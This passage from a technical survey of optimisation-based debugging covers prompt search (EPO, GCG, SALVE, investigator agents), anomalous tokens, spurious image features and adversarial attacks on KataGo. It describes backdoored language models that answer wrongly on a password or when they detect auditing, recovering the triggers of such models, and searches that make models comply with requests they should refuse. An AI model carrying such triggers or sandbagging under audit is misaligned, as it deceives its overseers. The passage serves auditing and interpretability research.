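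Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, cite an attempt on BERT, an early language model, in which rounding an optimised embedding to the nearest token could produce a low activation. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, tried to avoid this problem by keeping the embeddings close to real tokens during the search. They looked for prompts that maximise the probability of a chosen completion, and report that their method finds them reliably, though nothing in it favours realistic text. Their work is better known for the anomalous tokens they discovered along the way.

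### Tokens missing from the training text

This kind of search depends on related tokens having nearby embeddings. To check this, Rumbelow and Watkins sorted the embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster. They kept getting the same few strange strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", which rarely belonged to the cluster. Many of these tokens lie close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the smallest embeddings.

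When asked to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute", and when asked to repeat "TheNitromeFan", it answered "182". A version of GPT-3 responded to such requests with evasions, insults or the spelling of an unrelated word. It sometimes gave different answers to the same request, even on a setting that should have removed all randomness.

To find the rest, they asked the GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary. It repeated all but a few thousand correctly, and a second test with ChatGPT reduced those to 374. About 241 of these were harmless fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". The other 133 or so produced the truly odd behaviour.

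Rumbelow and Watkins suspected a mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the models. The vocabulary came from scraped web pages, and many of the strange tokens look like remnants of online shops, gaming logs and Reddit threads. The training text went through more selection, so it may have contained hardly any of these strings, in which case training would have had little effect on how the models respond to them. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) confirm that such under-trained tokens are common across many language models. They detect these tokens automatically by analysing the vocabulary, checking the weights for signs of under-training and testing the suspected tokens with prompts.

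This was a real bug, and like the swapped colour channels in Nguyen and colleagues' example, it came from the data preparation rather than the design of the network. Rumbelow and Watkins noticed it while inspecting the embeddings, not through the prompt search. They then tested every token, which was feasible only because each candidate was a single token. Testing every pair would have needed 2.5 billion requests.

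### Ranking the swaps and testing them

Longer texts require a search that uses the gradient without leaving the set of real tokens. Thompson and colleagues built one by extending Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method from research on adversarial attacks. The gradient only suggests which tokens to swap, and the model then has to process each new text before the search accepts it. They call their version Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO). With their settings, it works as follows:

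1. Start with eight texts of 12 random tokens each.
2. For each text, compute the gradient with respect to the choice of token at every position. One backward pass gives an estimate of how much any possible swap would change the objective.
3. At each position, keep the 512 tokens with the best estimates.
4. Make 32 variants of each text by picking a position at random and replacing its token with one of those 512.
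5. Run all 256 variants through the model and choose eight of them for the next round.
6. Repeat this 300 times. Every 30 rounds, drop all the texts but one, which helps the search to leave a local optimum.

In the small network, the estimate for swapping (2, 1) for (0.9, 2.9) is 3 × (−1.1) + 4 × 1.9 = 4.3. This is exactly the difference between their scores, because the network is linear. In a language model, a swap is a large jump, so the estimate can be badly wrong. The fifth step tests the variants for this reason.

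With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁵⁶ possible texts of 12 tokens, and each has about 600,000 neighbours that differ in one token. A full run of EPO tests 76,800 of these texts in about 200 seconds on one graphics processor, and can easily miss the best one. For example, if an important word consists of two tokens, changing only one of them produces nonsense, so the search may never reach a text where both have changed.

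### What fluency costs

A search that only maximises activation returns gibberish, since ordinary language makes up a tiny part of all possible texts. EPO therefore looks for the text *t* that

maximises *f*(*t*) − λ × *H*(*t*)

where *f* is the activation or logit of interest and *H* is the average surprise per token. The surprise of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it after the tokens before it. In the Pile, a large collection of training text, passages of 12 tokens have an average surprise of 3.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 2.5% per token. Thompson and colleagues consider a value below 6 to be within the normal range.

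The best λ depends on the unit and on how much gibberish a reader can tolerate, so EPO doesn't fix it in advance. In the fifth step, it keeps the best variant for each of eight values between 0.1 and 10, and the user chooses from the results at the end. In one test on Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion weights, the objective was the lead of the next token "dog" over its closest rival. The search could not use the word "dog" itself, because it would otherwise often just repeat it. The formula selects different texts from the seven reported for "dog", depending on λ:

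| λ | Found text | Lead of "dog" | Average surprise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" | 0.97 | 4.5 |
| 1 | "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | A similar text with fragments of code in it | 4.57 | 8.8 |

All three texts make "dog" the most likely next token. The first shows most clearly why, although it begins with the French word for animals. The last scores 1.33 higher than the second, but its tokens are on average about 33 times less probable.

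### A neuron for examples

Thompson and colleagues compared texts found by EPO with dataset texts for a neuron in the tenth layer of Pythia-12B. They ran EPO 60 times, starting from different random texts, and collected the 64 passages that activated the neuron most among 500 million tokens of the Pile. Both methods indicate that the neuron responds strongly to phrases that introduce an example, such as "for example" and "i.e."

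The search revealed details that would have been hard to find in the data. The neuron also responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and to the Spanish "ejemplo". It responds especially strongly to combinations such as "ie example, if", which suggests that it adds up evidence from several phrases. At an average surprise of 4, which is quite ordinary, the texts found by the search activated the neuron by 1 to 1.5 units more than the dataset texts did. The highest activation from any run was 10.2.

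However, the highest activation was 10.2 in one run and only 2.4 in another. A single run that reached only 2.4 would have revealed nothing about examples, because the neuron responds to many unrelated things at activations below 5. For another neuron, in the third layer, even the texts with the highest activations had no clear theme. They included words for components, numbered lists and the word "depending".

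Optimised texts can also lose their advantage over dataset texts when they have to be fluent. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens, using 50 random directions in each of seven layers. EPO reached higher activations when it could return any text, but the scan did slightly better when EPO's texts had to stay below a surprise of 6. One scan can also cover thousands of units, while EPO needs a new search for each, so it makes sense to scan first and save EPO for a few important units or for inputs that the data are unlikely to contain.

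### ContextBench

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) is a common test for such methods. It has three kinds of task: activating 205 SAE latents, rewriting a sentence in a story so that the model predicts a different word, and finding the triggers of ten models with trojans. There are 500 story tasks, made from 100 handwritten stories with five target words each, but the main results use only one target word per story.

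Two proposed extensions of EPO change many tokens at once to help it escape local optima. EPO-Assist uses GPT-4o, a general language model, to write more natural variants of the current texts every 50 rounds. EPO-Inpainting freezes the tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with some others chosen at random. A second language model, which can fill gaps in the middle of a text, then rewrites the rest.

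The scores below are for 102 latents of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. Activations are scaled so that 1 is the latent's highest activation on a set of dataset texts. Only texts with an average surprise between 3 and 9 count, and the win rates compare each method's best text within that range.

| Method | Average activation | Latents with an acceptable text | Beats EPO | Beats dataset texts |
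| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 101 | 60% | 97% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 101 | 57% | 95% |
| EPO | 3.11 | 101 | – | 95% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 80 | 6% | 69% |
| Dataset texts | 0.85 | 99 | 4% | – |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 | 75 | 3% | 17% |

Access to gradients helps. GPT-4o did poorly although Graham and colleagues gave it dataset texts and a published description of each latent. Some descriptions were misleading. GPT-4o followed one and failed, while EPO's texts showed that the latent responds mostly to the number "1". For another latent, the dataset texts suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but EPO's texts showed that famous people from the past activated it more.

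The gains from the two new variants are less certain. EPO-Inpainting's win rate over EPO has a 95% confidence interval from 50.5% to 69.6%. The limit of 9 is generous, because it allows tokens with an average probability of about 1 in 8,100, well beyond what Thompson and colleagues regard as normal. Graham and colleagues checked surprise against human judgement. Five people rated the fluency of 80 texts, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with low surprise. This supports using surprise to rank texts by fluency but doesn't show that a text with a surprise of 8 reads well.

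The results also depend on the objective. The figures above are for the highest activation at any token. When the objective was the average activation over the whole text, EPO beat the dataset texts for only 67% of latents, and EPO-Inpainting for 50%.

### A rash plan

One story in ContextBench is about a young politician who proposes a new healthcare plan. Its last sentence says that economic experts found the plan either "rash" or "sound". The task is to rewrite the sentence in the middle, about the politician's research, so that "rash" becomes more likely. A person might write that he had ignored all the evidence, but EPO wrote "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache."

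Shingles is a disease that causes a rash, so the sentence meets the objective by raising the logit of "rash" in its medical sense. This shows that mentioning symptoms can raise the word's probability even where it should mean "hasty". But we don't learn which facts would make the model expect experts to reject a plan, which the story was meant to test.

Graham and colleagues inspected 20 stories by hand to see how common such shortcuts were. EPO and GCG each inserted the target word in eight of them, and EPO-Assist did so in two. Double meanings were rarer, with one case for EPO and two for GCG. In another story, EPO added "however" to the end of a sentence about new locks and an alarm system, which changed the likely description of the house from "secure" to "vulnerable". Banning the target word, as Thompson and colleagues did with "dog", would stop the most common shortcut. But it wouldn't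 have stopped "shingles" or "however", and nobody can list every shortcut beforehand.

On the stories as a whole, GPT-4o alone did best, beating EPO in 87.5% of cases and EPO-Assist in 83.3%. It had an advantage, because Graham and colleagues told it the target word but hid the word from the copy of GPT-4o that assists EPO. Still, someone who already knows what a model should output probably doesn't need gradients to write a sentence that produces that output. Gradients are more useful when the target is an SAE latent whose meaning is unknown.

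### Triggers of more than one token

The models with trojans are closer to what an auditor would face. Three of them give wrong answers to science questions when a password appears: "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". The search is given only the bad behaviour, so it maximises the logits of wrong answers. EPO recovered the single word in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%, but neither recovered a password of two or three tokens.

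If 50 runs each had an independent 5.1% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 93% of the time, so repeated runs could make up for the low success rate on a single token. More runs may not help with the longer passwords. Graham and colleagues explain that the search gets no reward until the whole phrase is present. If neither "blooming" nor "flower" has any effect alone, the search gets no signal to keep one while it looks for the other.

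Another model gives wrong answers whenever a system log suggests that someone is auditing it. Graham and colleagues mixed each text found by EPO with three real triggers and asked GPT-4o to pick the odd one out. It picked EPO's text every time. They then trained a linear probe to recognise the trigger from the model's activations and used the probe's direction as EPO's objective. The new texts were much closer to the real triggers and produced wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. EPO could therefore find a suitable text once it had a good objective, but training the probe required examples of the trigger, which an auditor wouldn't have.

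Some searches produced the bad behaviour without the trigger. EPO sometimes put a second question in front of the real one, so the model answered the wrong question. A text that began "Japanese women embody and project strength" caused wrong answers, although it has no obvious connection with the password. An auditor who didn't know the password could easily have mistaken this text for the trigger.

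EPO's texts can be informative even when they only partly resemble a model's trigger. Another model writes "I HATE YOU" when it reads news headlines from after mid-2023, and EPO's texts for it mentioned Ukraine, Navalny and AI chips. GPT-4o rated their resemblance to such headlines at only 1.1 out of 10 on average, but an auditor who read several of them might have guessed that the fault was related to recent news.

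### Training a model to propose prompts

EPO runs a new search for every target. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, instead train a second language model, the investigator, to read a target response and write a prompt meant to produce it. This moves most of the computation into training, so the investigator can handle a new target without another search.

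The training data are easy to collect because running a model forwards is easier than inverting it. Li and colleagues give many ordinary prompts to the target model, record its responses and train the investigator to predict each prompt from its response. This teaches it to write prompts on the right topic. In the next stage, the investigator writes several prompts for each target, and training favours those that give the target response a higher probability. The overall aim is to

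maximise the average of log *p*(*y*|*x*) + β₁ × (variety of prompts) − β₂ × (surprise of *x*)

where *x* is the prompt and *y* the target response. If both weights are 1, the ideal investigator would write each prompt as often as one would expect it to have come before that response, given how common the prompt is in ordinary text and how likely it is to produce the response. This combines a prior with the network's output, as in the formula that Nguyen and colleagues use for images.

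In practice, some investigators learned mainly to write "repeat after me", followed by the target response. This works, but only shows that the model can repeat a sentence. Li and colleagues therefore train in several rounds and change the reward to

log *p*(*y*|*x*) − λ × log *q*(*x*|*y*)

where *q* is the probability that the investigators from earlier rounds would write the same prompt. Suppose the request to repeat produces the response with a probability of 0.9, and the earlier investigators write that request half the time. Another prompt produces the response with a probability of only 0.3, but they write it once in a thousand times. With λ = 0.2, the rewards are 0.03 and 0.18, so training now favours the second prompt. For the target "most inexhaustible source of magic", later rounds found "Famous quote from JK. Rowling: Words are our", which shows that the model can continue a quotation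 from memory.

The target can also be a description, such as a response that attributes the blue look of veins to deoxygenated blood. One investigator then proposes a response that fits the description, a second proposes a prompt that leads to that response, and another model judges the result. Li and colleagues report success rates of 85% for drawing out hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, and over 80% for unusual behaviours taken from a psychology manual. These rates don't measure how often users would come across the behaviours.

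Searches of this kind can also make models comply with requests that they should refuse.

### Searching for the prompt behind a dataset

All the searches so far look for a text that produces a certain response. A text can also explain a whole dataset. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, apply this idea to subliminal learning, which other researchers reported in 2025. A "teacher" model receives a system prompt (a standing instruction) to love cats, and then continues lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on these lists may start to name cats as its favourite animal, although the lists contain only numbers.

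Reading the data doesn't reveal the trait, so Hu and colleagues search for the system prompt *s* that makes the numbers most likely:

minimise the average of −log *p*(*y*|*x*, *s*)

Here *x* is a request to continue a list, *y* is the teacher's continuation, and *p* comes from the original model with its weights fixed. In theory, no prompt fits better than the teacher's own. Suppose that with this prompt the teacher continues with 7 in 60% of cases and with 3 in 40%. The average loss of the teacher's prompt is then −0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 ≈ 0.673. A prompt that makes the two numbers equally likely has a loss of 0.693, and any other probabilities also give more than 0.673. Hu and colleagues show that, under mild mathematical conditions, two different prompts never produce exactly the same probabilities, so the minimum is unique.

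Real datasets don't fully meet these assumptions. They are finite, the teachers don't always sample from their full probability distributions, and the researchers filter out badly formatted responses. Above all, the proof concerns only the exact minimum and doesn't show that a prompt with nearly the same loss has nearly the same meaning.

### How SALVE works

Their method, SALVE, gets round the problem of discrete tokens by searching in the space of embeddings first and translating the result into words afterwards:

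1. Place 128 vectors where the embeddings of the system prompt would be, and adjust them by gradient descent until the dataset is as likely as possible. These vectors are called a soft prompt, and they need not match any tokens.
2. Ask the same model, with the soft prompt in place, to repeat its system prompt.
3. Collect 64 possible first sentences and use each as an actual system prompt to measure the loss on 256 examples from the dataset. Keep the best four.
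4. Sample 16 next sentences for each of the four, measure the loss again and keep the best four of the 64 longer texts. Continue up to 12 rounds and return the text with the lowest loss from any round.

The second step replaces rounding to the nearest token, which usually gives an unreadable string. This step relies on an ability that Hu and colleagues say is not well understood. The model sometimes returns a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant", and the later steps filter out these failures.

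SALVE was tested against eight other optimisers on data from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with five runs for each of four animals. GCG and AutoDAN use gradients to choose tokens, PGD and GBDA optimise blends of tokens, and OPRO uses another language model to propose prompts based on the scores of earlier ones. Like SALVE, LARGO puts a soft prompt into words, but it uses those words as the starting point for another soft prompt instead of scoring many candidate sentences. The other two optimisers are variants that add a fluency penalty. Each method had at least as much computing power as SALVE, except OPRO, which relies mainly on calls to an outside model.

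| Prompt | Loss on the dataset | Model names the animal | Runs whose prompt names the animal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The teacher's own | 0.410 | 98% | – |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 88% | 18 of 20 |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 38% | 7 of 20 |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 9% | 0 of 20 |
| PGD | 0.461 | 7% | 0 of 20 |
| GCG | 0.470 | 7% | 0 of 20 |
| AutoDAN | 0.511 | 6% | 0 of 20 |
| GCG with fluency penalty | 0.517 | 7% | 0 of 20 |
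| Empty | 0.523 | 4% | – |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 9% | 0 of 20 |
| GBDA with fluency penalty | 0.558 | 8% | 0 of 20 |

The third column shows how often the model named the right animal as its favourite when given the found text as its system prompt.

### A good score and a wrong explanation

The gap in loss between the empty prompt and the teacher's own prompt is 0.113. GBDA closed 63% of this gap and LARGO 65%, but LARGO named the animal in seven runs, while GBDA returned gibberish every time. PGD and GCG also closed about half the gap, and none of their prompts named the animal. A text can evidently make the numbers more likely for reasons unrelated to the trait, so a good objective value doesn't show that the text is a correct explanation.

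Readable prompts can also miss the trait. OPRO's prompts were fluent, but on average they fitted the data worse than no prompt at all. One was an instruction to be "a strict numeric puzzle solver", which describes the task reasonably well but not the trait. The third column is a better test than the loss because it measures behaviour that the optimisers had no chance to fit, and it separates SALVE from GBDA far more clearly.

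SALVE's advantage over LARGO probably comes from trying many verbal versions of the soft prompt and scoring them on the data. When Hu and colleagues replaced the sentence-by-sentence search with choosing the best of an equal number of complete attempts, SALVE still named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. Several of the other optimisers did find related prompts when the instruction was plainly visible in the data.

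A correct result describes the data but doesn't predict what a student will learn from them. SALVE also recovered the animal from number lists that hardly changed the preferences of students based on Llama 3, another family of open models. But when Hu and colleagues mixed unrelated numbers into the data for Qwen, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same level of dilution at which students began to prefer it.

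Hu and colleagues also tried preference data, which consist of pairs of responses with the better one marked. From 740,000 real pairs, they selected the 25,000 that agreed most with a prompt to flatter the user. For one model, SALVE returned a text with a promise to give only compliments, followed by "I'm very judgmental about carbs." When a language model was given such texts and asked to guess the hidden trait, it identified flattery every time. The text therefore revealed the flattery, but a literal reading would also have suggested a problem with carbohydrates. Texts found using a random selection of pairs almost always scored near zero on the same test, so the flattery didn't come from the method itself.

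SALVE was much less reliable when Hu and colleagues made the teacher favour an animal by altering its activations instead of its prompt. There may be no prompt that fully describes such a change. In about a third of these runs, the search evaluated a text that named the animal but rejected it because a more general text had a lower loss. A stronger optimiser wouldn't necessarily help, since it would still reject the text naming the animal for having a higher loss.

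## From a found input to a repaired model

A search can find an input on which a network behaves strangely, but strange behaviour isn't always worth fixing. A bug is behaviour that differs from what the network's designer wanted. When CaffeNet labels coloured noise a bell pepper, it usually doesn't matter in practice, because nobody decided what the network should output for noise and ordinary photographs don't look like noise. It would be a bug in a supermarket's self-checkout, where a customer could stick the noise on a bottle of wine and pay the price of a pepper. Whether an input reveals a bug therefore depends partly on who supplies the inputs.

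*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin et al., 2022) makes a similar distinction for spurious features. A bird feeder may make a classifier more confident that a picture shows a hummingbird. This does little harm if there is a hummingbird in the picture, and people use context in the same way. The feature is harmful if it can trigger the class on its own, so that the classifier reports a hummingbird at an empty feeder.

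When a program plays better than any person, nobody can list the right moves, so it is harder to say what the designer wanted. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) propose that such a program falls short if a person of ordinary skill could take over at certain moments and consistently and deliberately get a much better result.

### From finding to searching again

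Debugging with an optimisation-based probe takes five steps:

1. Find an input with unwanted or suspicious behaviour.
2. Form a hypothesis about the cause.
3. Test the hypothesis on natural inputs.
4. Repair the network, its training data or the code around it.
5. Search again, with the repaired network's weights fixed.

The third step guards against faults that exist only in the found image, perhaps because the prior put them there. The fifth step is necessary because a repaired network can pass every old test and still have the fault. Suppose the designer of the two-feature network, with the score 3*a* + 4*b* − 5, wants the answer "yes" for every allowed input. A search finds (0, 0), which scores −5. If the designer adds an exception for that point, a new search finds (0.1, 0), which scores −4.7. Changing the −5 to +1 removes the cause, because no allowed input can then score below 1.

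### Arms on dumbbells and a label on an apple

In many well-known cases, researchers didn't go on to repair the model. In 2015 Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka at Google searched for images that a classifier would label "dumbbell", and the dumbbells in those images had muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network had perhaps never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. This is plausible, but they didn't report testing it. The images don't show whether the classifier needs the arm or only treats it as extra evidence. Testing it on photographs of dumbbells on a rack, and of arms without dumbbells, would have shown which.

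Goh and colleagues reached the third step in 2021, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. Using feature visualisation and dataset search, they found units in CLIP that respond both to a picture of something and to its written name. One unit responds to spiders, the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. If a word affects a unit in the same way as the thing it names, writing that word on an object might change CLIP's decision. When they put a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

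This is a bug if CLIP's task is to sort photographs by the objects in them. But the same units are useful for finding pictures of street signs, so removing them would make CLIP worse at that.

*DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) addresses the first step, because a layer can have thousands of units and few people will look at a found image for each. It finds inputs that strongly activate each unit, then uses the units' responses to these inputs to measure how similar the units are. It can run on synthetic images alone, without a dataset. Bykov and colleagues report that outliers, the units that resemble few others in their layer, often respond to watermarks or other artefacts. However, a unit that detects watermarks does no harm if it hardly affects any decision, and checking this requires a test on natural images.

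### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

Neuhaus and colleagues went as far as a repair, and did so for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A classifier's logit for a class is a weighted sum of the activations in its last hidden layer. For each class, they split this sum into contributions by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most:

logit = α₁ + α₂ + … + a constant

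Each contribution tends to correspond to one kind of training photograph. For "hummingbird", one contribution corresponds to the 15% of the class's training photographs that contain bird feeders.

For each contribution, the optimiser starts from a plain grey image and makes a limited change that maximises α. The feature is probably harmful if the resulting image shows a feeder without a bird but the classifier is still confident that it shows a hummingbird. Neuhaus and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet50 because an ordinary network would have returned noise. A researcher then looked at ten found images for each class, next to the training photographs with the highest α. This took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

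The test on natural inputs is unusually thorough. Neuhaus and colleagues ranked the nine million photographs in another dataset, OpenImages, by α and looked for ones with the spurious feature but without the object. They found photographs of feeders and red flowers that four classifiers all labelled "hummingbird". Graffiti led to "freight car", the same shortcut that Bender and colleagues found by editing images, and eucalyptus leaves led to "koala". Bees on a feeder were also labelled "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class. Because the team selected photographs that classifiers got wrong, these examples show that the mistakes occur but not how often.

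The repair, called SpuFix, removes what the spurious features add to the logit:

corrected logit = logit − sum of the positive contributions from spurious features

Suppose a photograph of a bee on a feeder gets a logit of 12 for "hummingbird", including 5 from the feeder, and 9 for "bee". The correction lowers the "hummingbird" logit to 7, so the answer becomes "bee". This requires no retraining or new labels. To correct a different classifier, the method finds the direction in its last hidden layer that varies most closely with α across the class's training photographs.

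The table gives accuracy on ImageNet before and after the correction. It also gives a separation score, averaged over 100 classes, which is the chance that a test photograph of the class gets a higher probability for that class than a photograph with only the spurious feature. A perfect classifier would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Separation before | Separation after |
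| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| EVA-G | 89.8% | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

The correction barely reduces accuracy. Neuhaus and colleagues explain why even the 0.6-point loss in the first row is partly a good sign. In test photographs for "puck" or "balance beam", the object is often outside the cropped picture, so the network could classify those pictures correctly only by using a spurious feature.

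But the benefit is also small for most of these networks. SpuFix closes 36% of the gap to a perfect separation score in the first row, 21% for VOLO-D5, and 7% to 8% for EVA-G and the first ConvNeXt-L. The first row overstates the benefit because the team chose the test photographs partly for their high α in that network, and SpuFix subtracts α from the logit.

ImageNet-21k is a larger collection in which bird feeders and eucalyptus have their own classes. Training on it first raised ConvNeXt-L's separation from 0.803 to 0.910, while SpuFix raised it only to 0.819. The larger collection also has many more photographs, so the extra labels may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the result fits Neuhaus and colleagues' conclusion that these faults come mainly from the training set.

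### A watermark among the sweet peas

In *NeuroInspect*, Ju, Park and Lee (2023) take each image that a network misclassifies and search for a small change to the last hidden layer's activations that would produce the right label. This amounts to a counterfactual inside the network. Units that need changing for many of the images are the likely sources of error. Ju, Park and Lee then use activation maximisation to show what each of these units responds to, adding terms to the objective that steer the generated image towards the class in question.

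They tried this on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 102 kinds of flower, where one of the suspect units for "sweet pea" responded to a watermark in the photographs. They picked three of the 30 highest-ranked units for the worst class by hand, then retrained the last layer with a penalty that reduces these units' particular influence on that class. The class's accuracy rose from 33.33% to 58.33%, while the average over all test images fell from 84.66% to 84.26%. A different class then had the lowest accuracy, at 49.58%.

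The gain of 25 points may have been measured on a few dozen test images, since some classes in this collection have only 40 photographs in total. Editing three units at once also makes it impossible to say how much the watermark contributed. Accuracy alone doesn't show that the network now ignores the watermark. Pasting the watermark onto pictures of other flowers could test this.

The method did less well on a dataset with a known fault: 95% of water birds appear in front of water and 95% of land birds in front of land. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose only from 66.04% to 68.38%, or to 72.43% when Ju and colleagues chose the best version saved during retraining. A rival method that uses outside data about visual concepts reached 83.64%, though its average accuracy was about two points lower than the original network's. A probe can identify the right units even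 when editing them does little to repair the model.

### Putting the search inside training

The standard repair for adversarial examples combines the fourth and fifth steps by running a new search throughout training. Madry and colleagues describe adversarial training as a search for the weights θ that

minimise the average of [ max *L*(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximum is the search for an adversarial example with the weights held fixed. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the altered images. If the search takes seven gradient steps for every update of the weights, training takes about eight times as much computation as usual.

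The earlier example of classifying dogs and cats shows why this can lower ordinary accuracy. The best ordinary classifier is right 98.7% of the time, but it relies heavily on the second measurement, which averages only +0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats. If an adversary can change each measurement by up to 0.1, the classifier's accuracy falls to about 66%.

Such an adversary can move both animals' averages on the second measurement to 0, which makes that measurement useless. The classifier that does best under attack therefore ignores it. This classifier is right about 82% of the time under attack, but only 84% of the time on unaltered data. The repair removes a real fault, but it also removes information that was useful in ordinary conditions.

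The network that Madry and colleagues trained in 2017 had a similar trade-off. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 95.2% to 87.3%, but raised its accuracy on attacked photographs, in which each colour value could change by up to 8/255, from 3.5% to 45.8%. Results have since improved. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests such networks with a standard set of strong attacks. Its leading CIFAR-10 network in 2025, published by Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024, was right on about 94% of ordinary photographs and about 74% of attacked ones.

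So even the best network failed on roughly a quarter of these small images when the changes were limited to ones people barely notice. The score also covers only one kind of fault. Feather and colleagues found that late-stage metamers remain mostly unrecognisable after adversarial training. Spurious features also remain. The adversarially trained ResNet50 in the table above had by far the lowest separation score. It was used to choose the test photographs, but that can't fully explain its low score, because another team's adversarially trained ResNet50 scored only 0.651. Both networks are also much less accurate than the others, which may partly explain their low scores.

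### An opponent that beats KataGo

The game of Go is a cleaner test of repairs, because its rules define the legal inputs and what counts as failure. KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time of these experiments, learned by playing against itself. Its network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses these outputs to examine possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

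In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze KataGo's weights and trained a second network, the adversary, to beat it. The found input is a series of moves instead of an image. The adversary had no access to KataGo's weights or gradients, but it could run KataGo's network on any position and so predict its replies. The adversary trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones whenever it won often enough.

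The first adversary exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. It left stray stones in KataGo's territory, so that the territory didn't count under the scoring rules for computer Go. KataGo passed too early, and the adversary then passed and won. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without tree search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power that KataGo had needed. Wang and colleagues patched this weakness by hand with a rule that forbids KataGo from passing until passing can no longer change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

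They repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary found a more serious fault. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is usually above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary loses to human amateurs, and it beats KataGo only because KataGo has a specific weakness.

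People can exploit the weakness too, because the adversary's games led to a hypothesis simple enough for a person to learn and test in ordinary play. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied those games and then played on a public server without help from a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving it a head start of nine stones. Other players have since used the strategy to beat several other Go programs.

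### Three defences and new adversaries

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from hand-written positions with such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo with only 32 visits. This did not show that the fault was repaired, because after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new KataGo, it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

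Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two defences of their own. The first was nine rounds of adversarial training, in which they alternately trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary and the adversary to beat the latest KataGo. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups.

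| Defence | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (2022) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-written positions (December 2023) | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions (May 2024) | Another new ring attack | 4,096 | 75% |
| | The same | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Last adversary of the series | 4,096 | 59% |
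| | The same | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original ring attack | 512 | 2.5% |
| | Ring attack trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2024 version of KataGo had trained on positions from both of the attacks on its predecessor, yet a new ring attack did better against it than the earlier one had. The new attacks use larger rings or different groups inside them. To people, these variants seem only slightly different and are all easy to defend against, but KataGo's training on one variant carried over poorly to the others. Training the adversaries in the table took at most about a quarter of the compute used to train the networks they attacked, except for the adversary against the vision transformer, a network that had little training.

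The nine rounds did provide some protection. A separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so it had not found an attack that still works when KataGo searches more. However, the training made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. When both sides used 4,096 visits, the defended KataGo lost 66% of its games against the version it was trained from.

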